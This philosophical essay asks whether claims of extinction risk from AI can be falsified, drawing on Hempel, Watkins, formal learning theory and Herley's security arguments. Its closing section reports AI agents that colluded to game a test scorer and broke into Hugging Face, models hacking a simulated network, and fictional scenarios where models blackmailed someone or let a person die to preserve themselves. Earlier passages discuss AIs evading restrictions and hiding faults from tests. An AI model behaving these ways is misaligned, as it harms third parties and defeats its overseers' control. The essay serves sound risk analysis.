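Barnett and colleagues observed that people rarely if ever catch AIs plotting to kill everyone. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, the blogger S.K. replied that no existing model could take over or survive without humans, so a model would gain nothing by destroying them. A commenter on a repost of Barnett and colleagues' essay argued similarly that the dangerous behaviour may not appear, or may be trivially easy to counter, until AIs are very capable. Both replies explain why the absence of plots doesn't refute the theory. But they also imply that the theory predicts the same thing as its rivals on this point, so the absence of plots can't support it either.

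### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares divide the development of AI into "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist attempts to change its goals, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. They expect tests on weaker systems to be inconclusive because engineers can run their tests only in the first period, but their methods have to work on the first try in the second.

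Part of this is true by definition. An AI belongs to "after" only if an attempt to kill everyone would succeed, so everyone dies if such an AI makes the attempt. The other part, that an AI trained with current techniques would make the attempt, could be false. A commenter on one of Yudkowsky's later essays identified this as a crux. There is only one chance to get alignment right if failure produces an AI that schemes to seize power, but failure need not be fatal if it produces an AI that cheats to get a high score or behaves erratically.

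The discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reproduces an example from the book's supplement, in which you consider making your co-worker Bob dictator of the country and first try him out as mock dictator of a town. Bob may behave well there because the townspeople can still beat him up and take the job away, so the trial doesn't show how he would behave with an army. Researchers might try to fool an AI into believing it could take over, but they would need a theory of how its mind works to know whether the deception was convincing, and nobody could have tested that theory on a superintelligence.

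Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, compares the problem to launching space probes. NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes over eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers knew a great deal of physics and had earlier probes to learn from, but tests on Earth could not reproduce those eleven months. With the Viking 1 Mars lander, engineers could correct mistakes after launch by sending software updates. In 1982 an update meant to protect the lander's battery overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and it never received another update. Similarly, an AI that resists attempts to change its goals has disabled the means of correcting it.

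These cases show that people can learn a lot beforehand and still not learn enough, but not that this will happen with AI. One commenter thought the essay established only that AI safety could be an incredibly hard problem, a much weaker claim than the one in the book's title. Another pointed out that more careful checking on Earth could have prevented the Viking failure.

Barnett and colleagues reject the sharp line between before and after. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool, but nowhere near able to take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar middle range, in which developers can observe problems and correct them. They think this is how language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5. In the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an alignment researcher rewrote the story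 of Bob along these lines. In his version, many Bobs come one after another, first as interns, then as managers, and perhaps later as the real mayor of a town and the ruler of a province. He found it very unlikely that all of them would hide their intentions perfectly while still failing at other tasks. If humanity lost, he expected it to have had many chances and failed at each one.

Gradual progress gives researchers more chances to learn, but it doesn't guarantee that the last step will resemble the earlier ones. Someone who cooled water one degree at a time from 20°C to 1°C would see nothing to suggest that it was about to freeze. Other gradual processes, such as a rope fraying, usually give some warning, and nobody yet knows which kind AI progress resembles. The book's defenders also deny that its argument needs a sudden jump. *Contra Collier on IABIED* says the book's story of Sable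 was deliberately written about an AI that cannot improve itself much until well after it has disempowered humanity.

Most participants agree that people learn something from earlier failures. Carlsmith points out that humans have sometimes got complicated things right the first time, such as the Moon landing, by practising in situations that were similar enough but less dangerous. He takes the central worry to be that such practice isn't possible with AI. Another critic remarked that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, as an example of something that keeps working in a new setting. Participants still disagree about how much of what people learn from weak AIs will apply to an AI that could defeat humanity.

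S.K. also replies to the argument from gradual improvement with *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which a fictional company improves its AI generation by generation. Nobody notices that one generation is misaligned, because people can no longer read its reasoning. The scenario illustrates how a long series of corrections could fail, but because it is fiction, it is not evidence of how often this would happen.

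### Predictions about weaker systems

The book's theory has consequences even for AIs that cannot kill anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares see no simple, predictable relationship between what developers think they are asking for and the motivations an AI develops. Barnett and colleagues think the opposite. They argue that natural selection can shape a brain only indirectly, through genes, whereas gradient descent adjusts the whole network directly, so they expect training to resemble upbringing. A child raised where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very probably grow up to think so too. S.K. answers that upbringing has been much less successful at preventing extramarital sex.

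The two theories disagree here about systems that already exist, so they should predict different results. The table gives four predictions that seem to follow from Yudkowsky and Soares's view.

| Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Developers cannot foresee what motivations training will produce | Developers write down how a new model will behave in unfamiliar situations, and are nearly always right |
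| Correcting a fault in familiar situations often leaves it in place elsewhere | Corrected models almost never show the fault, even in situations unlike their training |
| AIs behave worse when they believe they could get away with it | AIs that believe nobody is watching behave just as well, generation after generation |
| Methods that align weaker AIs stop working on stronger ones | A method that researchers have fixed in advance keeps working through many large increases in ability |

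None of these mentions superintelligence. They are too vague to count as good tests, because "often" and "almost never" need numbers. But people can supply the numbers before they run the test, so the theory does not have to be functionally unfalsifiable.

The alignment researcher who had described the many Bobs asked whether any evidence from current AIs would change his opponents' expectations. One of them replied that either of two results would substantially change their expectations, though probably not their overall view. The first was for models to come close to zero failures on the safety tasks within their abilities, which would mean, for instance, almost never lying in their written reasoning or deleting a user's whole codebase. The second was for researchers to fully understand GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019.

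Another participant warned against driving failure rates to zero, because researchers would mistake falling rates for progress. The concern is sensible if developers train directly against the tests, because an AI may learn to hide a fault instead of losing it, and the failure rate would fall either way. But a defender who reads high failure rates as misalignment and low ones as concealment has made the theory compatible with every result. To avoid this, the defender has to name a test that an AI hiding its faults would fail. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a network, might eventually provide one.

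His own view also has testable consequences. If developers fail to align their AIs, he expects harmful tendencies to grow continuously from one generation to the next and to become visible in the real world long before the AIs could kill everyone. A serious takeover attempt without smaller incidents first would be strong evidence against his view, although it might come too late for anyone to act on that evidence.

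If all four predictions in the table failed, Yudkowsky and Soares would lose their main reasons for believing the thesis, but it could still be true. New alignment methods that succeeded by relying on a much better understanding of AI than people have today would not refute it either, because its "if" part covers only AIs built with something like present understanding. S.K. seems to overlook this possibility in arguing that anyone who rejects the book's case must think that ultrapowerful AIs are impossible, that alignment is easy to achieve by testing weak AIs, or that it is easy to transfer from them. Alignment could also be hard and people could still achieve it.

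### Extinction-level Goodhart's Law

Since direct tests are dangerous and tests on weaker AIs may not carry over, researchers might hope to study the question mathematically. Kovarik and colleagues examined what this would take, using a more general claim than the book's, *Extinction-level* Goodhart's Law. Goodhart's Law says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, a school that rewards teachers for test scores may get higher scores but no better education. The extinction-level version is the hypothesis that virtually any goal will result in human extinction if an agent pursues it to the extreme. Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether this is true.

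They distinguish a weak version, in which extinction occurs only in the limit of extreme optimisation, from a quantitative version, which would estimate how much optimisation is needed. They leave the weak version informal, but if E(g, m) means that pursuing goal g with an amount m of optimisation leads to extinction, one way to write it, ignoring "virtually", is:

∀g∃k∀m(m ≥ k → E(g, m))

The weak version is that for every goal there is some level *k* of optimisation such that pursuing the goal at *k* or above leads to extinction. No harmless AI could refute this, because its level may have been below *k*. A version that gave a figure for *k* would be falsifiable, just as the book's thesis is once it has a figure for *n*. The weak version also doesn't imply that anyone could reach *k*, so a person who isn't worried about AI can accept it.

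Kovarik and colleagues set out a representative argument for the weak version.

1. People cannot specify their values perfectly, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of physics.
2. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has an incentive to disrupt its surroundings, since it can use almost anything as a resource.
3. Humans depend on those surroundings, so enough disruption would kill them. They might also resist, which would give the agent a reason to remove them first.
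4. Restrictions on a sufficiently powerful agent will fail by default.

They illustrate the last step with a robot whose makers draw a chalk circle around it and order it to stay inside. The robot could bribe a human to act for it, build a second robot without that order, rub out the chalk, or do something nobody had thought of. Frequent human correction may not solve the problem either, because an AI that learns continually from human feedback can be regarded as pursuing another imperfect goal, maximising people's approval.

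A model that can test this argument must include the factors the argument relies on, though it need not be accurate in every detail. Kovarik and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, who has pointed a rocket straight at the Moon, and Bob, who thinks it will miss because the Moon will have moved. A model in which the Moon stands still cannot settle their disagreement, however precisely they solve it.

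By the same reasoning, a model of extinction by AI must include what each step of the argument relies on. The things that people care about must not be basic elements of the model, so a model in which the agent chooses between actions labelled "help" and "harm" is useless. The agent must be able to modify or dismantle virtually anything, and some outcome must represent human extinction. The agent must also have at least one way around restrictions, such as influencing other agents or copying itself. Finally, the model's designers must have tried to represent reality, so chess would not count as a model of medieval war.

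For a rigorous result, an outstanding team of experts would also have to find near-optimal strategies for the agent and prove that they are near-optimal. Experts can do this for toy problems and some variants of poker. The real world meets every condition except this one. Each condition seems to make a model harder to solve, so Kovarik and colleagues suspect that any model rich enough to test the argument may be too complicated to analyse. If so, current scientific methods might be unable to tell whether the danger of extinction by AI is real.

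A proof that nobody dies in some simple model would therefore do little to refute the book's thesis, because the model may have left out whatever makes AI dangerous. A proof that everybody dies would be equally weak support if the model's designers had reduced human values to a single variable and given the agent an action that destroys it.

Kovarik and colleagues have not proved that informative models must be unsolvable. They show with examples that their conditions are independent of one another, but an ingenious model might still satisfy all of them and be simple enough to solve. They also point out that a model experts cannot solve may still be useful for experiments, and that researchers could split the question into parts and study each in a simpler model. For example, one model might show when an agent gains by disabling its restrictions, and another how the harm from a slightly wrong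 goal changes as the agent becomes more powerful. Researchers would then have to argue that the parts behave the same way when combined.

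## Open-ended claims and the claim that alignment is necessary

The thesis that a superintelligence built with today's techniques would kill everyone is falsifiable if it includes a time limit. Without one, it means that such an AI would kill everyone sooner or later. This is an all-and-some statement, which has the form "for every x there is some y", and observation can neither verify nor refute most statements of that form. The claim that solving alignment is necessary for safety has the same problem, because it is equivalent to an all-and-some statement.

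### "Every substance has a solvent"

Hempel's example of an all-and-some statement was "every substance has a solvent". If R(x, y) means that x dissolves in y, this becomes:

∀x∃y R(x, y)

To verify that every substance has a solvent, chemists would have to find one for each substance, including those that nobody has made yet. To refute it, they would have to show that some substance dissolves in nothing, but even after ten thousand liquids had failed, the next might dissolve it. The denial, "some substance dissolves in nothing" or ∃x∀y ¬R(x, y), is no easier to settle, because verifying it would mean refuting the original statement, and refuting it would mean verifying the original.

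Watkins compared believing such a statement to believing that a house is haunted. Hearing rustling at night slightly supports the belief, but a quiet night doesn't refute it, because ghosts are often said to be invisible. His more serious example was determinism. Each discovery of a scientific law supports it, but when scientists can't find a law, determinists can reply that nobody has discovered it yet. Watkins thought such doctrines were meaningful, either true or false, and useful as guides to research. He denied only that they were empirical, since they are compatible with every finite set of observations.

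Hempel thought that they were empirical because evidence could count for or against them. Roughly, on his definition, an observation report confirms a hypothesis if it implies that the hypothesis would be true in a world containing only the objects the report mentions, and disconfirms it if it implies that the hypothesis would be false in that world.

Watkins objected that this makes confirmation too easy. "All ravens are black" is equivalent to "everything is either black or not a raven", so a white swan and a black shoe both confirm it. He thought that only a serious but unsuccessful search for counterexamples confirms a claim. To test "all swans are white", one should ask a swan keeper whether he has ever seen a swan of another colour, and the thousands of white ones he has seen matter little until he answers. No such question can test the claim about solvents, because no observation would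 be a counterexample. Hempel suggested in a letter that chemists could take one substance and try the possible solvents one at a time. Watkins replied that this could not rule out even one solvent, since a lump of sugar that stays solid in one glass of water does not prove that sugar is insoluble in water.

In *Empirical Statements And Falsifiability*, Hempel (1958) answered that Watkins was mistaken. Hempel's theory entails that if some evidence could confirm a sentence, other evidence could disconfirm it, namely whatever would confirm the sentence's denial. Suppose a chemist reports that a pebble dissolves neither in some water nor in itself. In a world containing only the pebble and the water, the pebble would have no solvent, so on his theory the report disconfirms "every substance has a solvent".

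The theorem answers Watkins if chemists can observe that one thing does not dissolve in another. But a pebble's failure to dissolve in one glass of water is hardly a reason to doubt that pebbles have a solvent. Hempel's conclusion is easier to defend with probabilities. Someone who thinks that a soluble substance would probably dissolve in one of the thousand most common liquids should become less confident that a substance is soluble after all thousand have failed to dissolve it. As in the mermaid example, Watkins could fairly reply that this expectation comes from other beliefs, not from the statement alone.

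A general law could also count against the statement. Watkins noted that it conflicts with the falsifiable hypothesis "gold is insoluble". If that hypothesis had survived severe tests, chemists would have had good reason to believe that not every substance has a solvent, just as physicists have good reason to reject perpetual motion machines. (In fact gold dissolves in a mixture of nitric and hydrochloric acid.)

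### Mothers and soul-mates

Some all-and-some statements are falsifiable. Hempel complained that Watkins never explicitly addressed whether any are, which seems unfair, because Watkins had proposed a test for telling the falsifiable ones from the rest. He compared "everybody has a mother" with "everybody has a soul-mate". If a mother is someone to whom a person was once joined by an umbilical cord, investigators know where to look for her. They can trace the person's life back to its beginning, and if he started in a test tube and was never joined to anybody, the statement is false. They don't know where to look for a soul-mate, so a lonely life does not refute "everybody has a soul-mate somewhere".

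According to Watkins, an all-and-some statement is falsifiable if it leads to bounded existential statements, which people can check by searching a definite region. He added that specifying more closely how the two things are related can turn an unfalsifiable all-and-some statement into an ordinary testable hypothesis.

Now take the claim that every unaligned superintelligence will eventually cause a disaster, where a disaster is any event that disempowers humanity. If S stands for "is a superintelligence", L for "is aligned", and D(x, z) now means that x causes a disaster in year z, the claim is:

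∀x((Sx ∧ ¬Lx) → ∃z D(x, z))

This claim is like the soul-mate statement, except that to refute it people would have to search the whole future instead of the whole world. An unaligned superintelligence that has done no harm for three hundred years may still cause a disaster in the next year. People also could not verify the claim by watching one such system cause a disaster, because it covers all such systems.

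One kind of case would refute the claim as it stands. Suppose engineers permanently switch off an unaligned superintelligence after thirty harmless years, delete every copy and stop everything it had started. Its record is then complete and contains no disaster. A defender would probably reply that it *would* have caused one if the engineers had left it running. The defender may have meant this all along, but it is a counterfactual claim that the record does not settle.

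To pass Watkins's test, the defender has to say when in the future to look. They can give either a date or a recognisable event, just as we look to a person's birth to find their mother. For example, the defender might predict a disaster within a year of the AI gaining control of most of the world's weapons, and people could then check that year.

The defender must also keep the words "cause a disaster". A looser version is "if anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone eventually dies", meaning that humanity eventually goes extinct. If E(z) means that there are no humans alive in year z, this is:

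∀x(Sx → ∃z E(z))

Here the "some" part no longer mentions x, so a single extinction would make the statement true of every superintelligence. This would hold even if an asteroid killed the last humans a million years after the last AI had stopped working. The same asteroid would verify "if anyone eats toast, everyone eventually dies". The looser version is therefore verifiable, at least for an observer who isn't human, but only because it no longer requires any connection between the extinction and AI.

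### The order of "all" and "some"

Another common worry is that every alignment method fails at some level of capability. If F(m, k) means that method m fails to align an AI at level k, the worry is:

∀m∃k F(m, k)

A method that has worked at fifty levels may fail at the fifty-first, so no finite series of successes refutes this. No finite series of failures verifies it either, because someone may invent a better method tomorrow. Its denial is the hope that some method works at every level:

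∃m∀k ¬F(m, k)

Neither side can demand a decisive observation from the other, since whatever verified one claim would refute the other.

Swapping "all" and "some" also changes a claim's meaning. "Everybody has a mother" is true, but "somebody is everybody's mother" is false. This gives four different claims about alignment methods, and it may help to think of a growing child who needs a coat.

| Claim | Form | The child's coat |
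|---|---|---|
| Every method fails at some level | ∀m∃k F(m, k) | Every coat is the wrong size at some age |
| At some level, every method fails | ∃k∀m F(m, k) | At some age, no coat fits |
| Some method works at every level | ∃m∀k ¬F(m, k) | One coat fits at every age |
| At every level, some method works | ∀k∃m ¬F(m, k) | At every age, some coat fits |

Every coat is the wrong size for a child at some age, but at every age some coat fits. Similarly, someone can believe that every alignment method eventually fails and still expect people to keep AI aligned forever by replacing each method before it fails. If researchers watched ten methods fail one after another as AIs improved, they would have some evidence that every method fails at some level of capability, but it would be a mistake to infer that there is a level at which no method works.

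Parents can see when a child is outgrowing a coat, and a tight coat does little harm. With AI, people might not notice that a method was about to fail, and the failure might leave them no chance to try another. So if every method fails at some level, it matters whether there will be warning before each failure and whether the next method will be ready.

All four claims could become easier to settle if capability had a highest possible level, which the laws of physics might ensure. "Some method works at every level" would then concern a finite list of levels, and researchers could in principle verify it by trying one method at each level. But the tests at the highest levels would be extremely dangerous if the method failed.

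### What endless inquiry could settle

All-and-some statements also occur outside ghost stories and AI. *tol introduction*, a student's notes from a class with the philosopher Kevin Kelly, says that almost all the questions scientists have actually studied are neither verifiable nor falsifiable. Kelly studies what investigators can achieve in such cases if they can keep collecting evidence forever and may change their minds.

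Schulte and Juhl (1996), in *Epistemology, Reliable Inquiry and Topology*, illustrate his results with the hypothesis that there are only finitely many kinds of elementary particle. Every year, physicists report whether they have discovered a new kind. No number of reports can verify or refute the hypothesis. But suppose the physicists answer "no" in years when they discover a new kind and "yes, finitely many" in all other years. If the hypothesis is true, the discoveries eventually stop and the physicists answer "yes" forever afterwards. If it is false, they keep returning to "no".

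Kelly and Schulte (1995), in *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*, call this verification in the limit. A method verifies a hypothesis in the limit if it eventually settles on "true" whenever the hypothesis is true, and never does when the hypothesis is false. Refutation in the limit is the corresponding standard for "false". A method that meets both standards decides the hypothesis in the limit.

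No method, including the physicists', decides the particle hypothesis in the limit. To prove this, Schulte and Juhl imagine a demon who controls the discoveries.

1. The demon supplies new particles until the physicists conclude that there are infinitely many.
2. He then supplies none until they conclude that there are only finitely many, at which point he starts again.
3. If they ever settle on "finitely many", he supplies new particles forever, so they are wrong.
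4. If they settle on "infinitely many", he never supplies another, so they are wrong again.
5. If they never settle, their method has failed anyway.

The order of "all" and "some" in a claim affects what investigators can achieve. The table shows the best they can do in general, assuming that observation can settle each individual case. Kelly and Schulte credit the underlying results to E. M. Gold and Hilary Putnam, who published them in 1965.

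| Form | Example | With certainty | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | "All swans are white" | Refutable | Decidable |
| Some | "There is a non-white swan" | Verifiable | Decidable |
| Some, then all | "Some method works at every level" | Neither | Verifiable |
| All, then some | "Every method fails at some level" | Neither | Refutable |

Suppose that alignment researchers number all the possible methods and test the first one on more and more capable AIs. Whenever a method fails, they start again with the next. They answer "yes, some method works at every level of capability" except when a method has just failed. If some method does work at every level, they will reach one after finitely many failures and answer "yes" from then on. If none does, they will keep replacing methods forever.

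Researchers will never know that they have reached the right method, because it might fail the next test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) borrows William James's phrase that "no bell tolls" when inquirers have found the truth.

The encyclopedia entry also shows the danger of waiting for a refutation before changing your mind. Suppose you know that either all but finitely many swans are white, or all but finitely many are black. Neither hypothesis is falsifiable. If you start with the first and keep it until something contradicts it, you could see only black swans for the rest of your life and dismiss them all as exceptions. A better rule, which always leads to the right answer in the end, is to switch whenever more than 70% of the swans you have seen are the other colour. A company that treats every failure of its alignment method as an isolated exception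 makes the same mistake as the person who dismisses every black swan.

In Kelly's model, the evidence never stops, so inquirers survive all their mistakes. Schulte and Juhl note that real experimenters may change what they are studying so much that they can no longer learn other things about it. A disaster that disempowered humanity would be an extreme example, because it would end the experiments. Even if a good alignment method exists, the researchers' procedure is sure to reach it only if humanity survives every earlier failure and remains in control.

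Another assumption is that terms keep the same meaning as the number of cases grows. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) points out that arguments about learning in the limit require this. "Aligned" may not meet this condition. If it means "does what the user asks" for a chatbot but something much harder to define for an AI that runs a country, successes with chatbots don't belong to the same series as successes with that AI.

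According to *Computability Limits of Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026), there are properties of an average that no computer program can reliably learn from a stream of random data, even if the program is allowed to change its answer any number of times.

Convergence in the limit is also a very easy standard to meet. Someone who answers "no AI will ever disempower humanity" every day until one does, and "one has" from then on, changes their mind at most once and is guaranteed to end up with the right answer. But they never warn anybody. Kelly's results are about which questions people could answer eventually, while a government deciding whether to allow a superintelligence needs an answer beforehand.

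### Necessary and sufficient

Cormac Herley, a security researcher at Microsoft, has proved a result about passwords and other defences that also applies to AI. It concerns the difference between a necessary condition for safety, which safety requires, and a sufficient condition, which guarantees it. His proof goes as follows, with alignment in place of a password rule.

1. Let Y be the set of systems that will always avoid bad outcomes. For AI, it contains the superintelligences that never cause a disaster.
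2. A disaster proves that a system is not in Y. But nobody can observe that a system *is* in Y, because its first disaster may still be to come. Herley calls a set like this "untestable".
3. Let X be the set of systems that have the proposed defence. Here it contains the aligned superintelligences, identified by a criterion that people fixed in advance.
4. "Alignment is necessary for safety" means that everything in Y is also in X. To refute it, someone would have to find a system that is in Y but not in X, which would be an unaligned superintelligence that never causes a disaster. Inspectors might establish that it was unaligned. By step 2, they could not observe that it would never cause a disaster, so no observation refutes the claim.
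5. "Alignment is sufficient for safety" means that everything in X is also in Y. One aligned superintelligence that causes a disaster would refute this.

In symbols, the two claims are:

Necessary: ∀x((Sx ∧ ¬Lx) → ∃z D(x, z))

Sufficient: ∀x((Sx ∧ Lx) → ∀z ¬D(x, z))

The claim that alignment is necessary therefore means that every unaligned superintelligence will eventually cause a disaster. This claim contains both an "all" and a "some", whereas the claim that alignment is sufficient contains only an "all". The exception for systems that no longer exist also applies here. If the owner closes a bank account before anyone guesses its password, the password has turned out to be in Y. Herley's proof assumes that people want the protection to continue.

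The proof works for any proposed defence, even an absurd one. No observation refutes "a superintelligence is safe only if its builders wear hats", because a superintelligence built by engineers without hats could always cause a disaster next year. Irrefutability therefore supports the alignment claim no more than it supports the claim about the devil verse. The alignment claim differs from the hat claim because people have given reasons why unaligned systems would cause disasters.

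Herley's result concerns only strict refutation, so evidence could still gradually accumulate against the claim that alignment is necessary if many unaligned superintelligences existed for centuries without causing harm.

Herley warns that it is easy to mistake a sufficient condition for a necessary one. Suppose that random passwords of more than 40 characters are sufficient to keep attackers out. Every account that stays safe with such a password supports this claim, but is equally consistent with the claim that passwords must be that long. Someone who mistakes the first claim for the second will never observe anything that contradicts the second. The same could happen if ten companies used one alignment method and their superintelligences caused no trouble. People might conclude that the method was necessary, although a simpler one might have worked as well.

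When there are several defences, mistaking sufficient ones for necessary ones can make safety look impossible. Using a different password for every account is sufficient to stop a theft at one company from exposing your accounts elsewhere. But someone with a hundred accounts and a random 40-bit password for each would have to remember 4,525 random bits, which Herley compares to memorising π to 1,362 places. For AI, keeping a system's design secret might be sufficient to prevent rivals from copying it, and publishing the design might be sufficient for outsiders to find its flaws. Nobody can do both, so people who wrongly believed that each was necessary would have to conclude that no AI could be safe.

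### Ways round the result

Security experts often replace "safe" with a list of goals that they can check, such as resisting every known type of attack. AI developers could similarly define a safe system as one that passes certain tests. Anyone could then observe whether a system meets the definition, though meeting it might not prevent bad outcomes. A disaster caused by a system that had passed every test would refute the claim that the tests are sufficient, but no observation could refute the claim that passing them is necessary.

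Another approach is to define a safe system as one for which a bad outcome *cannot* happen. Every system that is safe in this sense is in Y, but the set of such systems is untestable too, since nobody can observe an impossibility. Herley adds that "if you don't do X, a bad outcome can occur" is a tautology, since it only means that whatever X has not made impossible can happen. This is right if "solving alignment" means making a disaster impossible. If alignment has an independent criterion, though, "without alignment, a disaster can occur" is not a tautology. It would be false of an unaligned superintelligence that could not affect anything outside a sealed room, if such a room is possible. But no observation could establish that the AI could not affect anything outside.

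Some experts prefer to prove that a system is safe. They have proved, for instance, that Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a method by which two people can agree on a secret key, is secure if certain computations are too hard for an attacker. A successful attack could show that this assumption about what attackers *cannot* do is false. The proof shows only that the method is sufficient, and nobody claims it is the only way to share a key. To prove that a defence is necessary, experts have to assume that attackers *can* do something, such as steal the file in which a company keeps its scrambled passwords. No observation could show that this assumption is false, because an attack that nobody has seen may not have been tried yet.

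A proof that an AI design is safe might assume that the AI cannot alter the program that checks its goals, and the AI could refute that assumption by altering the program. A proof that alignment is necessary would need a different sort of assumption, such as that every unaligned superintelligence can find a way past all other safeguards and will eventually use it. Years of good behaviour would not refute that assumption. Herley and van Oorschot stress in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* that a proof alone gives no information about the real world, and that only observation can show how well its assumptions fit.

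A more modest claim is that alignment research makes AI *safer*. Herley argues that even this is unfalsifiable unless someone says when the improvement should be visible. Lifeboats make no difference to passengers' experience unless the ship sinks. The remedy is to state when the defence should make a difference. "Lifeboats save lives when ships sink" is easy to test, and so is "AIs trained by this method are less likely to lie when lying would earn them a higher score".

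Finally, people can set a time limit. The claim that every unaligned superintelligence causes a disaster within ten years of its completion is falsifiable in the same way as the dated thesis about current techniques. Schulte and Juhl report a theorem about such limits. If each observation has only finitely many possible results, and investigators are guaranteed to find out for certain, eventually, whether a hypothesis is true, then there is a deadline by which they will know, and they can work it out in advance. So if the evidence takes a form such as yearly yes-or-no reports, anyone who wants a guarantee of certainty about an AI claim needs a claim with a deadline.

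The deadline has to be a definite number. "There is some number of years within which every unaligned superintelligence causes a disaster" is stronger than "every unaligned superintelligence eventually causes a disaster", because it sets the same deadline for all of them. But it is no easier to refute, because a defender whose ten-year deadline turns out to be wrong can propose twenty years instead.

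Even a deadline gives people less than they wanted, because ten years without an attack would refute the ten-year claim, but the AI may still attack in the eleventh. Herley made the same point about passwords. A definition of security that left out the future would be easy to test, but people want security because of what might happen later.

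## What tests and incidents have verified and refuted

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so no observation has yet settled the largest claims about AI risk. But people have made many smaller claims of the same logical form, and events in 2025 and 2026 settled some of them.

In the argument about whether MIRI's theories are falsifiable, Martin Randall extracted a list of predictions from *The Power of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky's 2007 essay for MIRI. The predictions were that an AI can do interesting things over the internet without a robot body, get money, be charismatic, send a ship to Mars, prove the Riemann hypothesis and cure cancer. Randall thought that they had aged very well but had been unfalsifiable all along. If Anthropic's AI model Claude had lacked charisma in 2025, "an AI can be charismatic" could still have been true, because another AI might have had some.

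The essay doesn't state the predictions in this form. Yudkowsky mocks people who ask where an AI would get money by pointing out that the first humans didn't find banknotes lying around either. The Riemann hypothesis appears with a trip to Mars, a unified theory of physics and a cure for ageing in a list of things that would sound wrong if someone promised them all together. He answers that people have already used a single power, human intelligence, to cure smallpox, build aeroplanes and tame fire.

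His claim is therefore closer to "one AI could do all of these things" than to Randall's list. If M stands for "sends a ship to Mars" and R for "proves the Riemann hypothesis", the difference is:

One AI could do both: ◇∃x(Ax ∧ Mx ∧ Rx)

Each is something an AI could do: ◇∃x(Ax ∧ Mx) ∧ ◇∃x(Ax ∧ Rx)

If one AI designs and launches a Mars rocket and another proves the Riemann hypothesis, both of Randall's predictions come true, but it doesn't follow that any single AI could do both.

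### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). It states that all the function's zeros (the inputs for which its value is zero), apart from some "trivial" ones, lie on a single line.

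The proof is correct, but whether it verifies "an AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis" depends on what counts as an AI proving something. *AI-assisted proof of Riemann Hypothesis passes independent verification* (The Innovation Insights, 2026) credits the AI with assistance, while *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (Euronews, 2026) credits it with the solution. Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two lines of thought and guided Claude to the right setting, and that Claude then far outpaced him.

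When two people carry a piano upstairs together, it doesn't follow that either of them carried it upstairs. Similarly, Alpöge and Claude's success verifies some claims about AI and not others:

- "An AI can contribute essential ideas to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis" is verified.
- "A mathematician and an AI can prove it together" is verified.
- "An AI can prove it without any mathematical ideas from a person" is not verified, and has not been refuted either.

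The claim that no AI would ever help to prove the hypothesis has been refuted, but the claim that no AI would prove it alone has not. The second claim would now be harder to refute, because even if a future AI produced a proof unaided, critics could suspect that it had learned from the existing proof.

"Prove" is also ambiguous. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs, without a human-readable version. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide, still a working draft, that takes the main steps from the Lean code. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, shortened the code to about 76,000 lines. Someone who thinks an argument becomes a proof only when a person has understood all of it would say the verification comes later.

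The same questions arise about the prediction "some AI will disempower humanity". If a general used AI to seize power over the whole world, people could dispute whether the AI or the general had done it, unless they had agreed in advance how much human help the prediction allows.

### A break-in, a simulated network and a blackmail scenario

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from the AI evaluation organisation METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), drew on about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote while reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents sent one another.

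OpenAI had given the agents a test of hacking skill in which some tasks were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and began looking for ways to cheat. Within hours they could produce the right answers. But they believed an automated scorer would also check *how* they had obtained each answer, so they tried to find out how it worked in order to defeat the check. OpenAI had never switched this check on. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found that these agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought the research would be useful and were inclined to help their "peers".

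The UK government's AI Security Institute tested only whether AI models could break into a simulated company network it had built, called Zero Energy, which had strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest taking 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. But the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start.

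GPT-5.6 Sol's failures did not refute "some AI can break into this network", and one success by another model was enough to verify it.

Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment" tested what models would do in fictional scenarios, so no real people were harmed. In one scenario, a model read an email revealing that an employee was having an affair and blackmailed him. In another, several models let a person die to preserve themselves.

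| Case | Existential claim verified | Universal denial refuted | Stronger claim left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Some AI agents attack a real company although nobody told them to | No AI agent attacks a company unless someone tells it to | Some AI agents would try to take control from humanity |
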